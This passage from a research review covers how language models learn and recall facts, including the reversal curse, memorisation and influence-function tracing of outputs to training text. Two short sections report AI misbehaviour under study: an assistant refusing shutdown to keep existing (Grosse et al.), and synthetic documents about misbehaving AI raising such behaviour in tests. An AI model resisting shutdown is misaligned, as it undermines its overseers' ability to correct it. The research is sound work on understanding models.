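To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's activations at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one wording with the facts in a fixed order, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name. At that word, accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had learned which employer follows a given name, date, city, university and subject, so it lacked most of those cues when a question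 included only the name. When the model had been trained on five wordings with the facts shuffled, the classifier could read every fact almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared.

This happens because, in a text that never varies, the birth date identifies a person about as well as the name does, so attaching the employer to the name would not lower the pretraining loss. The birth date was the only fact that always came straight after the name, and the model answered 33% of the birth date questions correctly. The model had encoded nearly all of the facts but could recall few of them.

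Allen-Zhu and Li also found other ways to make the facts usable. When they mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, even with one biography each. The model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. Giving some people, whom they call celebrities, varied biographies also raised accuracy for people who had only one. Training on many pages about famous scientists may therefore help a model answer questions about an obscure scientist with a single web page.

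### Facts that run one way

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model can learn a fact in one direction and show no sign of it in the other. They wrote 30 facts about invented celebrities with the name first (Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time") and another 30 with the description first (the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne). They reworded each fact 30 times without changing the order, then fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, on the result.

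The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, produced the right name 96.7% of the time when its training sentences put the description first and the question gave the description. When the sentences put the name first and the question gave the name, it produced the right description 50% of the time, partly because a description is harder to match exactly. When the question reversed the training order, accuracy was 0.1% for description-first sentences and 0% for name-first sentences.

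A model could score zero despite partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities of correct and random names. In one run with the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random one. They found no statistically significant difference at any model size. Adding other facts in both orders did not help, nor did enlarging the dataset from about 3,000 examples to 40,000.

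The models can easily reverse a sentence of the form "A is B" when it is in the prompt, so they don't lack the logic. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the failure comes from the training step, which changes what the model predicts after A but doesn't require it to predict A after B.

"The Reversal Curse" also tested for the effect in GPT-4, using real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When it was given the parent and asked for the child, it answered correctly at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning test because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training text, and GPT-4 may also have learned in later training to avoid questions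 about private people. Llama-1 models without any such later training showed the same gap.

The training objective accounts for at least part of the problem. In one reversal test in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama scored 0%, compared with about 80% for GLM, which is pretrained by filling in blanks. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forward and in reverse, keeping names and similar phrases intact. With the same amount of computing, these models did far better on reversal tasks than conventionally trained ones. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more text alone won't solve the problem, because most facts occur rarely and many therefore appear in only one order.

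Allen-Zhu and Li also tested a model like BERT, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Even when trained on varied biographies, it could not answer questions about people unless the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as the parts of a date.

A list of triples is therefore an incomplete description of a model's contents. For the triple (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer), a model may output the mother's name when asked about Cruise but fail to output Cruise's name when asked about Pfeiffer's son, so an inventory would need an entry for each direction.

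### Small gains and slow losses

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts through pretraining. They continued the original training from checkpoints of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, replacing a small part of the corpus with 120 invented passages, including one about the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars.

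The models received 40 of the passages ten times in identical form, another 40 in ten different paraphrases, and the last 40 only once. Repeated exposures were 100 training steps apart, or about 420 million tokens. After each step, the researchers measured the log-probability of the correct ending for 15 test sentences per passage. Five were exact sentences from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine several statements.

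The log-probability rose soon after each exposure and then fell, but repeated exposures raised it faster than forgetting lowered it. It rose most for exact sentences and least for combined statements. Identical copies produced higher peaks than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster. By step 2,000, about a thousand steps after the last exposure, both groups had similar gains.

The loss after the last peak follows a simple rule:

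share of the gain lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂ / t₁)

Steps are counted from the peak, so the model loses as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. For exact sentences in the 7-billion-parameter model at the middle checkpoint, *a* was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. Across all checkpoints and types of test sentence, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.26. Because the gain is a difference in log-probability, the probability itself falls as a power of the number of steps.

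Gains from repeated exposures to a fact can add up only if the fact comes up again before the previous gain has disappeared. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between exposures that still allows this the learnability threshold, and suggest that it explains why models know so little about obscure subjects, however long they train. This would also fit the finding that models cite famous papers more accurately. However, the threshold is an extrapolation. The researchers didn't test whether the model would produce the facts in its answers, and they note that related facts in the corpus could change the threshold.

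Checkpoints that had already processed 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about equally from each exposure, so further training did not make the models learn faster. On this account, a bigger corpus helps mainly because more facts occur often enough to be retained. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. Training with 128 sequences per step instead of 2,048 produced larger gains, but they disappeared after dozens of times fewer tokens.

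### A plateau before recall

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models from scratch, usually with 44 million parameters. They used invented biographies in the style of Allen-Zhu and Li, but generated a new one each time a person appeared. For each person, they held back five of the 25 sentence templates per fact to test the model on sentences it had not seen about that person.

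They compared the model's loss with that of an ideal guesser who knows how common each answer is but nothing about any individual. With 200 equally likely universities, the guesser's loss is ln 200, or 5.3. The guesser's average loss over the six facts and their possible answers is about 6.8.

The model's loss fell quickly to the guesser's level as the model learned which cities, universities and employers were possible. The loss then stayed flat for a long time, and fell again when the model began to connect names with facts. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The same pattern appeared in models of up to 400 million parameters and in a recurrent network.

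During the plateau, the model's score on factual recall stays flat while changes that recall depends on take place inside it. To predict a birthplace from a name, the model's attention layers have to carry information from the name to the position just before the answer. Zucchet and colleagues tested whether this explains the plateau by training new models with attention patterns taken from different points in an earlier model's training. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. With patterns from step 500 or 1,000, it learned more slowly than with untrained patterns, probably because early in training the model attends to words that indicate the type of fact and neglects the name.

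Unequal exposure shortened the plateau. The researchers made the i-th most common person appear with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α means a more uneven distribution. In runs of 16,000 steps, plateaus were shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. However, the model took longer to learn about people who appeared rarely, so training on a small group first and then on everyone worked better. These results partly explain why celebrities helped in the earlier experiments.

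As soon as the model began to learn facts about people in the training set, it also became confident and wrong about people it had not seen, though less confident than about those in the training set. Fine-tuning on new people erased much of what the model had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced how much it had forgotten by the end but did not prevent the initial drop.

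Zucchet and colleagues regard these results as consistent with those from OLMo, where facts gained probability from the first exposure. OLMo had already processed at least 170 billion tokens, so its attention layers had probably learned to use names long before. Zucchet and colleagues did see more severe forgetting, which they attribute to larger changes in the training data.

### Hubble: random insertions in a web corpus

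In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of control to much larger models trained on ordinary web text. They trained eight main models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained one model on the plain corpus and another on the same corpus with added passages.

The additions include excerpts from popular and obscure books, recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, court cases, chats and benchmark questions. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned items to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer levels for the smaller collections. The items with no copies show what a model can do without having seen the text. To keep the counts accurate, the researchers removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the additions, then placed each copy between two ordinary documents.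 The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and did not lower the models' general performance.

For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger corpus on nearly all the tests. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. With 256 copies, a passage comes up about once every 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 2 billion in the larger one. The spacing in the smaller corpus is close to that in the OLMo experiment. With the larger corpus, the model has more time to forget the passage between exposures and more other text to learn. The comparison can't show how much each contributes to the dilution.

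Six more models with 1 billion parameters each received the insertions during only one half or quarter of training. The model that received them all in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, and the checkpoints showed that a model can forget passages once the copies stop. The model that received them in the last quarter memorised more than a model that received them throughout training. Two models trained on the same documents in a different order can therefore memorise different passages. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training.

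The number of copies also determined how easily an outsider could tell whether a passage had been in the training data. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, tested on excerpts from obscure books. The score is the probability that the model has a lower loss on a random inserted excerpt than on a random excerpt left out of the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

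| Copies in the corpus | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

The near-random score for a single copy agrees with the prediction by Morris and colleagues that membership inference fails for average passages in large corpora. The scores for 64 and 256 copies show that it can still work on a text that many websites have copied.

Larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a passage. After 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus could fill in missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy, provided the prompt contained enough of the rest of the biography. A separate set of models, trained on paraphrased biographies, could still recall the memorised details when the wording changed, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li's results.

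Memorising benchmark questions did not give the models a general skill. On WinoGrande, a test that asks which of two words fits a blank, the models did worse on slightly altered versions of memorised questions than on new ones. When a question's format was changed, accuracy could also fall as the number of copies in the training data rose.

Wei and colleagues also tried three methods for making a model forget half of the passages it had seen 256 times and remember the rest. All three damaged its memory of the passages it was supposed to keep. One would expect this if similar passages share parameters, though better methods might separate them.

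### Hazardous subjects and text about AI

Training experiments can also remove content. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the corpus and pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. They could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The researchers tested for the missing knowledge with substitute questions about related biology, so the results are weaker evidence of how much a model could help someone build a weapon.

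In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on different amounts of text about the behaviour of AI systems. Extra synthetic documents about AI systems acting against people's intentions made the models behave that way more often in tests. Extra documents about well-behaved systems reduced that behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. If the results hold for larger models, a map of what a model learned from its corpus would have to include its own behavioural tendencies as well as facts about the world. But the study deliberately added many synthetic documents, so the figures don't show how much the ordinary mix of news, research and science fiction about AI influences a model.

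### From small models to large ones

Most of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and much of the training text is artificial. Some of the patterns still hold across a wide range of model sizes. GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters failed equally at reversal. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar extraction results with a billion parameters and data on 20 million people. They say other researchers confirmed their findings on a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion parameters.

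The exact numbers are much less likely to carry over. Larger models memorise from fewer copies, but larger corpora dilute the copies, and commercial developers have increased both model and corpus size. The largest Hubble corpus has 500 billion tokens, while Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion. Sixteen copies were enough for a biography in Hubble, but a commercial model might need more or fewer.

The spacing of exposures differs even more. In the OLMo experiment, about 420 million tokens separated one mention of an invented fact from the next. A real fact that occurs ten times in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens comes up about once every 1.5 trillion tokens, an interval about 3,500 times longer. Estimating whether a model retains any trace of a fact over such an interval requires extrapolating the forgetting curve far beyond the thousand or so steps over which the researchers measured it.

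Invented facts are also harder to learn in one respect. Allen-Zhu and Li drew most details of each biography independently, whereas real facts support one another. For example, someone who held office in the French government probably worked in Paris. Well-known facts also appear in many wordings without researchers having to add them. The 9.7% accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of how much of its stored knowledge a commercial model can recall. It is more relevant to a fact that appears on one page, or on many pages that copied the same paragraph.

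Fine-tuning is another source of doubt, because it can overwrite older facts in a way that ordinary pretraining may not. Berglund and colleagues used it to save money, but they report that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same complete failure to reverse facts in models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning alone therefore can't explain the reversal curse.

Even the paired Hubble models reveal only the effect of the inserted passages. Both models in a pair were trained on almost all of the same web text, so comparing them cannot show what either learned from the remaining 99.9% of the corpus.

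## Tracing what a model says to the text it was trained on

To find out where a model learned something that nobody planted in its training data, researchers must work backwards from the finished model to ordinary web text. They can count how often the corpus mentions a subject, search the corpus for the exact words of an answer, or use the model's parameters to estimate which documents made that answer more likely. These approaches often lead to different documents.

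### Counting what the corpus contains

An inventory of a corpus records details such as which websites the text comes from, how many documents are copies, and which people and places the text mentions. Dodge and colleagues made one in 2021 for C4, a filtered collection of English web pages. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) did the same for several corpora.

Counting how often a corpus mentions two entities together can explain a lot about which facts a model fails to learn. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this for the two entities in each of 7,731 test facts, such as Warsaw and Poland. In a sample of 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed text, only 601 of the facts had at least ten such mentions, compared with 3,221 in the 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. A model trained on the Common Corpus sample got 3.6% of all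 the facts right, while one trained on Wikipedia got 13.4%, despite having slightly less text to learn from.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) had established the general pattern on much larger models, with up to 176 billion parameters. The researchers used entity linking, software that works out which person, place or thing a name refers to. For each question in several quizzes, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. The more such documents a question had, the more often the models answered it correctly. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

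Sindlinger and colleagues tested the role of these mentions more strictly by removing them. For each fact the Wikipedia model had learned, they deleted every sentence they could find that named both entities. If one of the entities was fairly rare, they also deleted the sentences that named it alone. Then they trained a new model on what was left. Of the roughly 660 facts that the first model got right, the new one got 261 wrong and about 400 right.

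Some of this survival is probably an artefact of the filter and the test. A sentence such as "He was born in Paris" doesn't name the person, so the filter could miss it. The test is multiple choice, with about 32 candidates per question, so a model can sometimes answer correctly by favouring common answers. Deleting "Warsaw" improved answers about other countries' capitals, because the model no longer ranked it above the right one. Still, a count of joint mentions predicts accuracy over thousands of questions much better than it explains any single answer.

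### Searching for the exact words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that searches the complete training text of three OLMo models while the user waits. The training text of the largest model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including text from later stages of training.

The search is fast because it uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and a program can find them by halving the list about 40 times. The tool can also find the longest match starting at a given word without trying phrases of different lengths. It looks up the whole rest of the response from that word on. The corpus almost never contains anything that long, but one of the two entries next to where it would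 be in the list shares the longest possible opening with it. In the same way, someone who looks up "Parisology" in a dictionary lands next to "Parisian".

The tool then works in five steps:

1. From each position in the response, it finds the longest stretch of tokens that occurs word for word in the corpus. A stretch may not run past the end of a sentence or line. The tool drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one.
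2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. To rank them, it multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and prefers the smallest products. Six common tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus give 10^−12. Three rare ones at 0.001% each give 10^−15, so a short phrase with unusual names can beat a long run of ordinary words.
3. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more.
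4. It merges overlapping stretches, and snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's prompt together with the response.

On 98 conversations, with responses of 458 tokens on average, the search took about 4.5 seconds.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model's response contains the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair,". The tool highlights them because the same text, including the comma, occurs in the corpus, and it lists ten documents that contain it. The user can open one, read the surrounding text and usually follow a link to the original web page. This helps the user judge whether the claim is true, but it doesn't show where the model learned it. Liu and colleagues warn against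 treating the retrieved documents as causes of the response or as evidence for it.

The same caution applies to calculations. The model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and one line of its solution shows the calculation for the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which is 210. The tool found that line word for word in the text the model was trained on after pretraining. The match doesn't show whether the model recalled the line or did the calculation.

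### Confident text without a source

Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, tested whether a model is repeating text from its training data when it is nearly certain of several tokens in a row. They took short quotations from 160 Wikipedia articles on cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics, and had the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model continue each one five times. They then searched the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, for every run of six tokens in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9.

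Of 4,701 such runs, 59% had no match in the corpus. The unmatched share was 33% for drugs, where long names and stock phrases recur throughout the medical literature, and 75% for nuclear physics. On each topic, 16% to 24% of the runs occurred between 1 and 49 times in the corpus, few enough for a person to read all the sources.

The figure of 59% is probably too high. The search index cut text into tokens differently from the model, so it could miss passages that are in the corpus. About a fifth of the runs repeated part of the prompt, and a model can be confident about a phrase simply because it is in the prompt. The researchers also measured the probabilities after applying a setting that favours likely tokens, so 0.9 corresponds to a somewhat lower value in the model's own prediction. These problems don't seem enough to explain away more than half of the runs, so high confidence is still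 a poor guide to copying, at least over six tokens. When the researchers changed the setting that favours likely tokens on the genetics prompts, the number of confident runs rose more than sixfold, while the share with a match stayed at about a third.

### Passages a model can recite

Longer passages give clearer evidence of memorisation. The most common test of verbatim memorisation gives the model the first k tokens of a training passage that is k + l tokens long. The model continues by always choosing the most probable next token. If the l tokens it produces all match the rest of the passage, the passage counts as extractable.

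*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of training text that can be extracted from a model grows with the size of the model, the number of copies in the corpus and the length of the prompt. All three relationships are log-linear, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount to the share. Later experiments with the Hubble models, in which copies were randomly assigned, confirmed that repetition is a cause of memorisation. A longer prompt can extract passages that a shorter one does not, so no model has a single memorised share.

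Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, found the standard test of memorisation too strict, because it counts a passage as forgotten if a single token is wrong. They gave the model 32 tokens of a passage and counted how many insertions, deletions and substitutions separated its next 64 tokens from the original. They also measured how far an ordinary compression program could shrink each passage. The model memorised simple passages, such as lists and repeated patterns, from fewer copies.

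More surprisingly, Duan and colleagues found that some complex passages that appeared only once in training stayed in memory through long stretches of further training. Some that a model could not reproduce at one checkpoint came back at a later one, even though the model had not been trained on them again. Adding random noise to the parameters could also bring passages back. They conclude that a model can store a passage even when the usual test does not detect it.

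This is hard to reconcile with the near-random detection of single copies in Hubble, although both can be true if only a few unusual passages behave this way. Some of the passages may also have had near-copies in the training data that weren't counted. One of Duan and colleagues' examples is a Spanish message from an automatic help bot in chat channels for Ubuntu, an operating system. The bot presumably posted similar messages many times. The researchers ruled out other passages that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens, but a message with slightly different wording would have passed that filter.

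A further refinement replaces the yes-or-no test with a probability. If a model picks tokens at random from its predictions, the chance that it produces a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token l)

If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the chance of producing the whole passage is about 60%. At 0.9 each, it is about one in 200, which is far more than a model could achieve without having memorised something. At three bits of surprise per token, which is typical of unfamiliar text, the chance would be 2^−150. The measure also detects passages that the standard test misses. If one token has a probability of 0.4 and a wrong alternative has 0.5, the standard test fails every time, even if the model gives every other token a probability of 1 and would produce the passage in 40% of random attempts.

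In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) applied probabilistic extraction to 200 whole books on 14 models and published the results in searchable form. The method needs a model's parameters and the book's text but not the training corpus, so it works on open-weight models whose developers have never said what they trained on. A high probability of extracting a passage shows that its words were in the training text, but they may have come from the book itself or from the many web pages that quote it.

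### Influence functions

Exact matching misses a document if the model learned a fact from it but states that fact in different words. Influence functions, which researchers borrowed from statistics, instead estimate how the model's output would change if training had left out one document or included it once more.

One could answer that exactly by training the model again without the document, but this would take a full training run for every document in the corpus. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

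influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and q is the query, a prompt and the response to be explained. L is the loss, the same penalty for bad predictions used in pretraining. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, a list of how much the loss changes for a small increase in each parameter. ∇L(q) is the same for the query. H, the Hessian, is a table of how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters move, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Dividing the result by N, the number of training documents, gives the predicted rise in the loss on the query if training had left out z. A positive influence therefore means that z made the response more likely.

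If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves the model's predictions on z also improves them on q. The Hessian accounts for the rest of the corpus. When many other documents strongly constrain a parameter, leaving out one document changes it very little.

A model with one parameter is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the training data are 100 numbers with an average of 5, and the model predicts the same value θ for all of them. The loss on a number z is (θ − z)², so training sets θ to the average, 5. The query is the number 8, on which the loss is 9. How much does a training example with the value 10 affect that loss?

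- The gradient on the query is 2 × (5 − 8) = −6.
- The gradient on the training example is 2 × (5 − 10) = −10.
- The Hessian is 2, so its inverse is ½.
- The influence is (−6) × ½ × (−10) = 30, and dividing by 100 gives a predicted rise of 0.30.

Retraining without the training example with the value 10 moves θ to 4.949 and raises the loss on the query by 0.306, to 9.306. Removing an example with the value 1 instead lowers the loss, because that example kept θ further from 8. The same formula predicts a fall of 0.24, and the true fall is 0.241.

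Language models fit the formula's assumptions much less well. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 billion billion entries, which is too many to store, and the matrix is too large to invert. EK-FAC, a widely used approximation, treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. Other methods compress the gradients by random projection, or leave out the Hessian and compare only the gradients. Long documents tend to have large gradients, so most methods also divide by the gradient's magnitude to keep these documents from dominating every ranking.

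A deeper problem is that the formula assumes training has reached the lowest point of the loss, as it does in the example with the 100 numbers. Developers stop training language models long before that. The formula then estimates how the model would change if the document were given slightly more or less weight while the model stayed close to its present state. This may differ from what a model would be like if it had been trained without the document.

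### From shared phrases to shared themes

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with about 300 million in earlier work. In one of their queries, an AI assistant declines to be shut down because it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared phrases with this response, such as "continue existing", but were about unrelated subjects such as church history and Israeli coalition politics. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science fiction story in which a computer named Hal seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential passage was about a man dying of thirst in the desert.

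Larger models showed the same shift across languages. *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the English passages that influenced the shutdown response also influenced its Korean and Turkish translations, and did so much more in larger models. A small fraction of the passages accounted for most of the influence, but no single passage contributed nearly enough information to supply a typical sentence, so the responses did not appear to be recited from individual documents.

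Grosse and colleagues also found that influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases in a training passage were in the opposite order from the query. This is the reversal curse, observed in the influence of training text. For example, a page that introduces the composer before the composition has little influence on the model's answer to a question that starts with the composition.

The researchers could search only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed passages with even more influence. They also left out the attention layers and everything after pretraining, although the assistant's refusal to be shut down came from a fine-tuned model.

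### Procedures behind simple mathematics

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to compare recalling a fact with working something out. It ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each response from two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that required a short calculation, such as the slope of a line through two points.

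For factual questions, the top 500 documents contained the answer in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For calculations, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The sample did contain documents with the result of at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but they ranked below the top 500.

The documents that most influenced the models' calculations tended to show how to do them. The top 100 documents included pages that gave the slope formula or implemented it in code for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the others, even though the questions used different numbers, whereas separate sets of documents influenced the answers to most factual questions. This overlap was mostly absent for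 questions that looked like the calculations but required no reasoning.

In terms of the four layers described at the start, the models seem to have learned how to do something rather than a list of results. However, the 5 million documents contain only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of a pretraining corpus. Ruis and colleagues concede that the sample might have missed rare documents from which the models retrieved their answers. They think this unlikely, since the calculations were simple and the documents they found were plainly relevant. The tasks were also narrow, so the result may not extend to other kinds of reasoning.

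### Influential text that does not state the fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a whole corpus in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. (This is a different Chang from the one whose team planted invented facts in OLMo.) They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, which has 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stores it for reuse in every later query. The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes.

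They traced 5,415 facts and compared TrackStar with BM25, a text search method that doesn't use the model, and with Gecko, a program that finds texts with similar meanings. To measure a passage's effect, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the probability of the answer |
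|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more than twice the effect on the model. In a second test, on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, even sentences labelled as stating the fact had less effect than the ones TrackStar selected.

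Many of the influential passages make an answer more plausible without stating it. The model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about another Ethiopian, Alemayehu Mariam. It presumably helped the model connect the first name with the country. For the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Some errors were just as easy to trace. The model gave the language of "Présent" as English, and one of the influential passages was a web page that repeated "only available in English". Other results were noise, such as a podcast about comics for the question of which city Cadillac was founded in.

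A model with only a rough idea of a person can thus guess the right answer from names and places, which also helps explain why so many facts survived the deletions by Sindlinger and colleagues. Such guessing may matter less in stronger models, since the passages TrackStar found stated the facts more often with larger models and more training.

Part of the gap, however, has a less interesting explanation. The one-step test starts from the finished model, so it measures which text would change the model now, which is not quite the same as which text shaped it during training. A sentence from which the model learned a fact early on may have little further effect, while an odd page can still change the model.

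The usual loss has the same weakness built into it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that its gradient for a token shrinks as the model becomes confident. They compare it with an alternative, the negative log-odds −ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct token:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

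When the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the usual loss shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth of its size. The token that states the fact is often the one the model has learned best, so it adds almost nothing to the document's score, while dozens of irrelevant tokens still contribute.

To test this, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each fact. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that EK-FAC found fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The share found by another method, TRAK, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Adding documents that only imitated the wording of the query made both methods worse. BM25 did well throughout because each fact contained a distinctive made-up name or set of words.

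Switching to the log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document helped a lot. In one setting, the simplest gradient method went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them. Chang and colleagues had gotten poor results with a version of the log-odds in TRAK, but they blamed this largely on applying the correction to whole passages, whereas Yu and colleagues apply it token by token. Nobody has yet shown how much these changes would affect the results for a full pretraining corpus, where the model learned most facts long before the final checkpoint.

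### Checks by retraining

The most direct way to check an influence score is to remove the text it marks as influential and train the model again. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for 15 points of English grammar, using models with 67 million parameters trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For example, the models had to prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence with "herself".

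For each point of grammar, the researchers set aside the sentences that directly illustrate it and ranked the rest by influence. They then removed the top 60,000, or 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. They measured accuracy on sentence pairs that they had not used for the ranking. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 points of grammar and all five starting models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. But removing the influential sentences for one point of grammar typically lowered accuracy on another by only 0.3 percentage points.

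Removing 60,000 sentences picked by BM25 did less harm, so shared vocabulary does not explain the effect of the influential sentences. They more often had part of the same grammatical structure. This is good evidence that influence functions can identify a large group of sentences a model depends on, but little evidence about whether any particular sentence in the group matters.

Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the top of the ranking, the part someone tracing a single answer would read. They used only grammatical patterns and facts that a model learned from the full corpus but not from a corpus with the relevant sentences removed. Up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set for patterns such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself", even though BM25 found the removed sentences perfectly for reflexives.

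Tracing worked worst for facts. At most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences named both entities in the fact for the Common Corpus model, and at most 26% did for the Wikipedia model. Most of the others named only one entity. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly because dividing by the length of the gradient favours very short texts. The percentages were this low even though the researchers had made the search easier by adding all the relevant sentences for each fact to their sample of 5 million.

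These experiments used small models, and repeating them with a commercial model would be too expensive. Recent work has done more to reduce the computing and storage these methods need than to check them at a larger scale. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for these methods, runs 3.2 times faster on average than the fastest earlier ones. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) aims to shrink the stored gradients. At one bit per number instead of 32, an index like TrackStar's would need less than 3 terabytes. But part of the paper's evidence still comes from fine-tuning GPT-2 on a small set of Wikipedia articles, then comparing predicted losses with the real losses of 100 models, each trained on a different half of the data.

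### What a match and an influence score establish

Anyone with the index can confirm an exact match, such as a page that contains the words about the Space Needle. That may be enough for a dispute over copyright or a leaked address, but it doesn't show whether the page affected the model. The absence of a match shows only that the model did not copy that wording.

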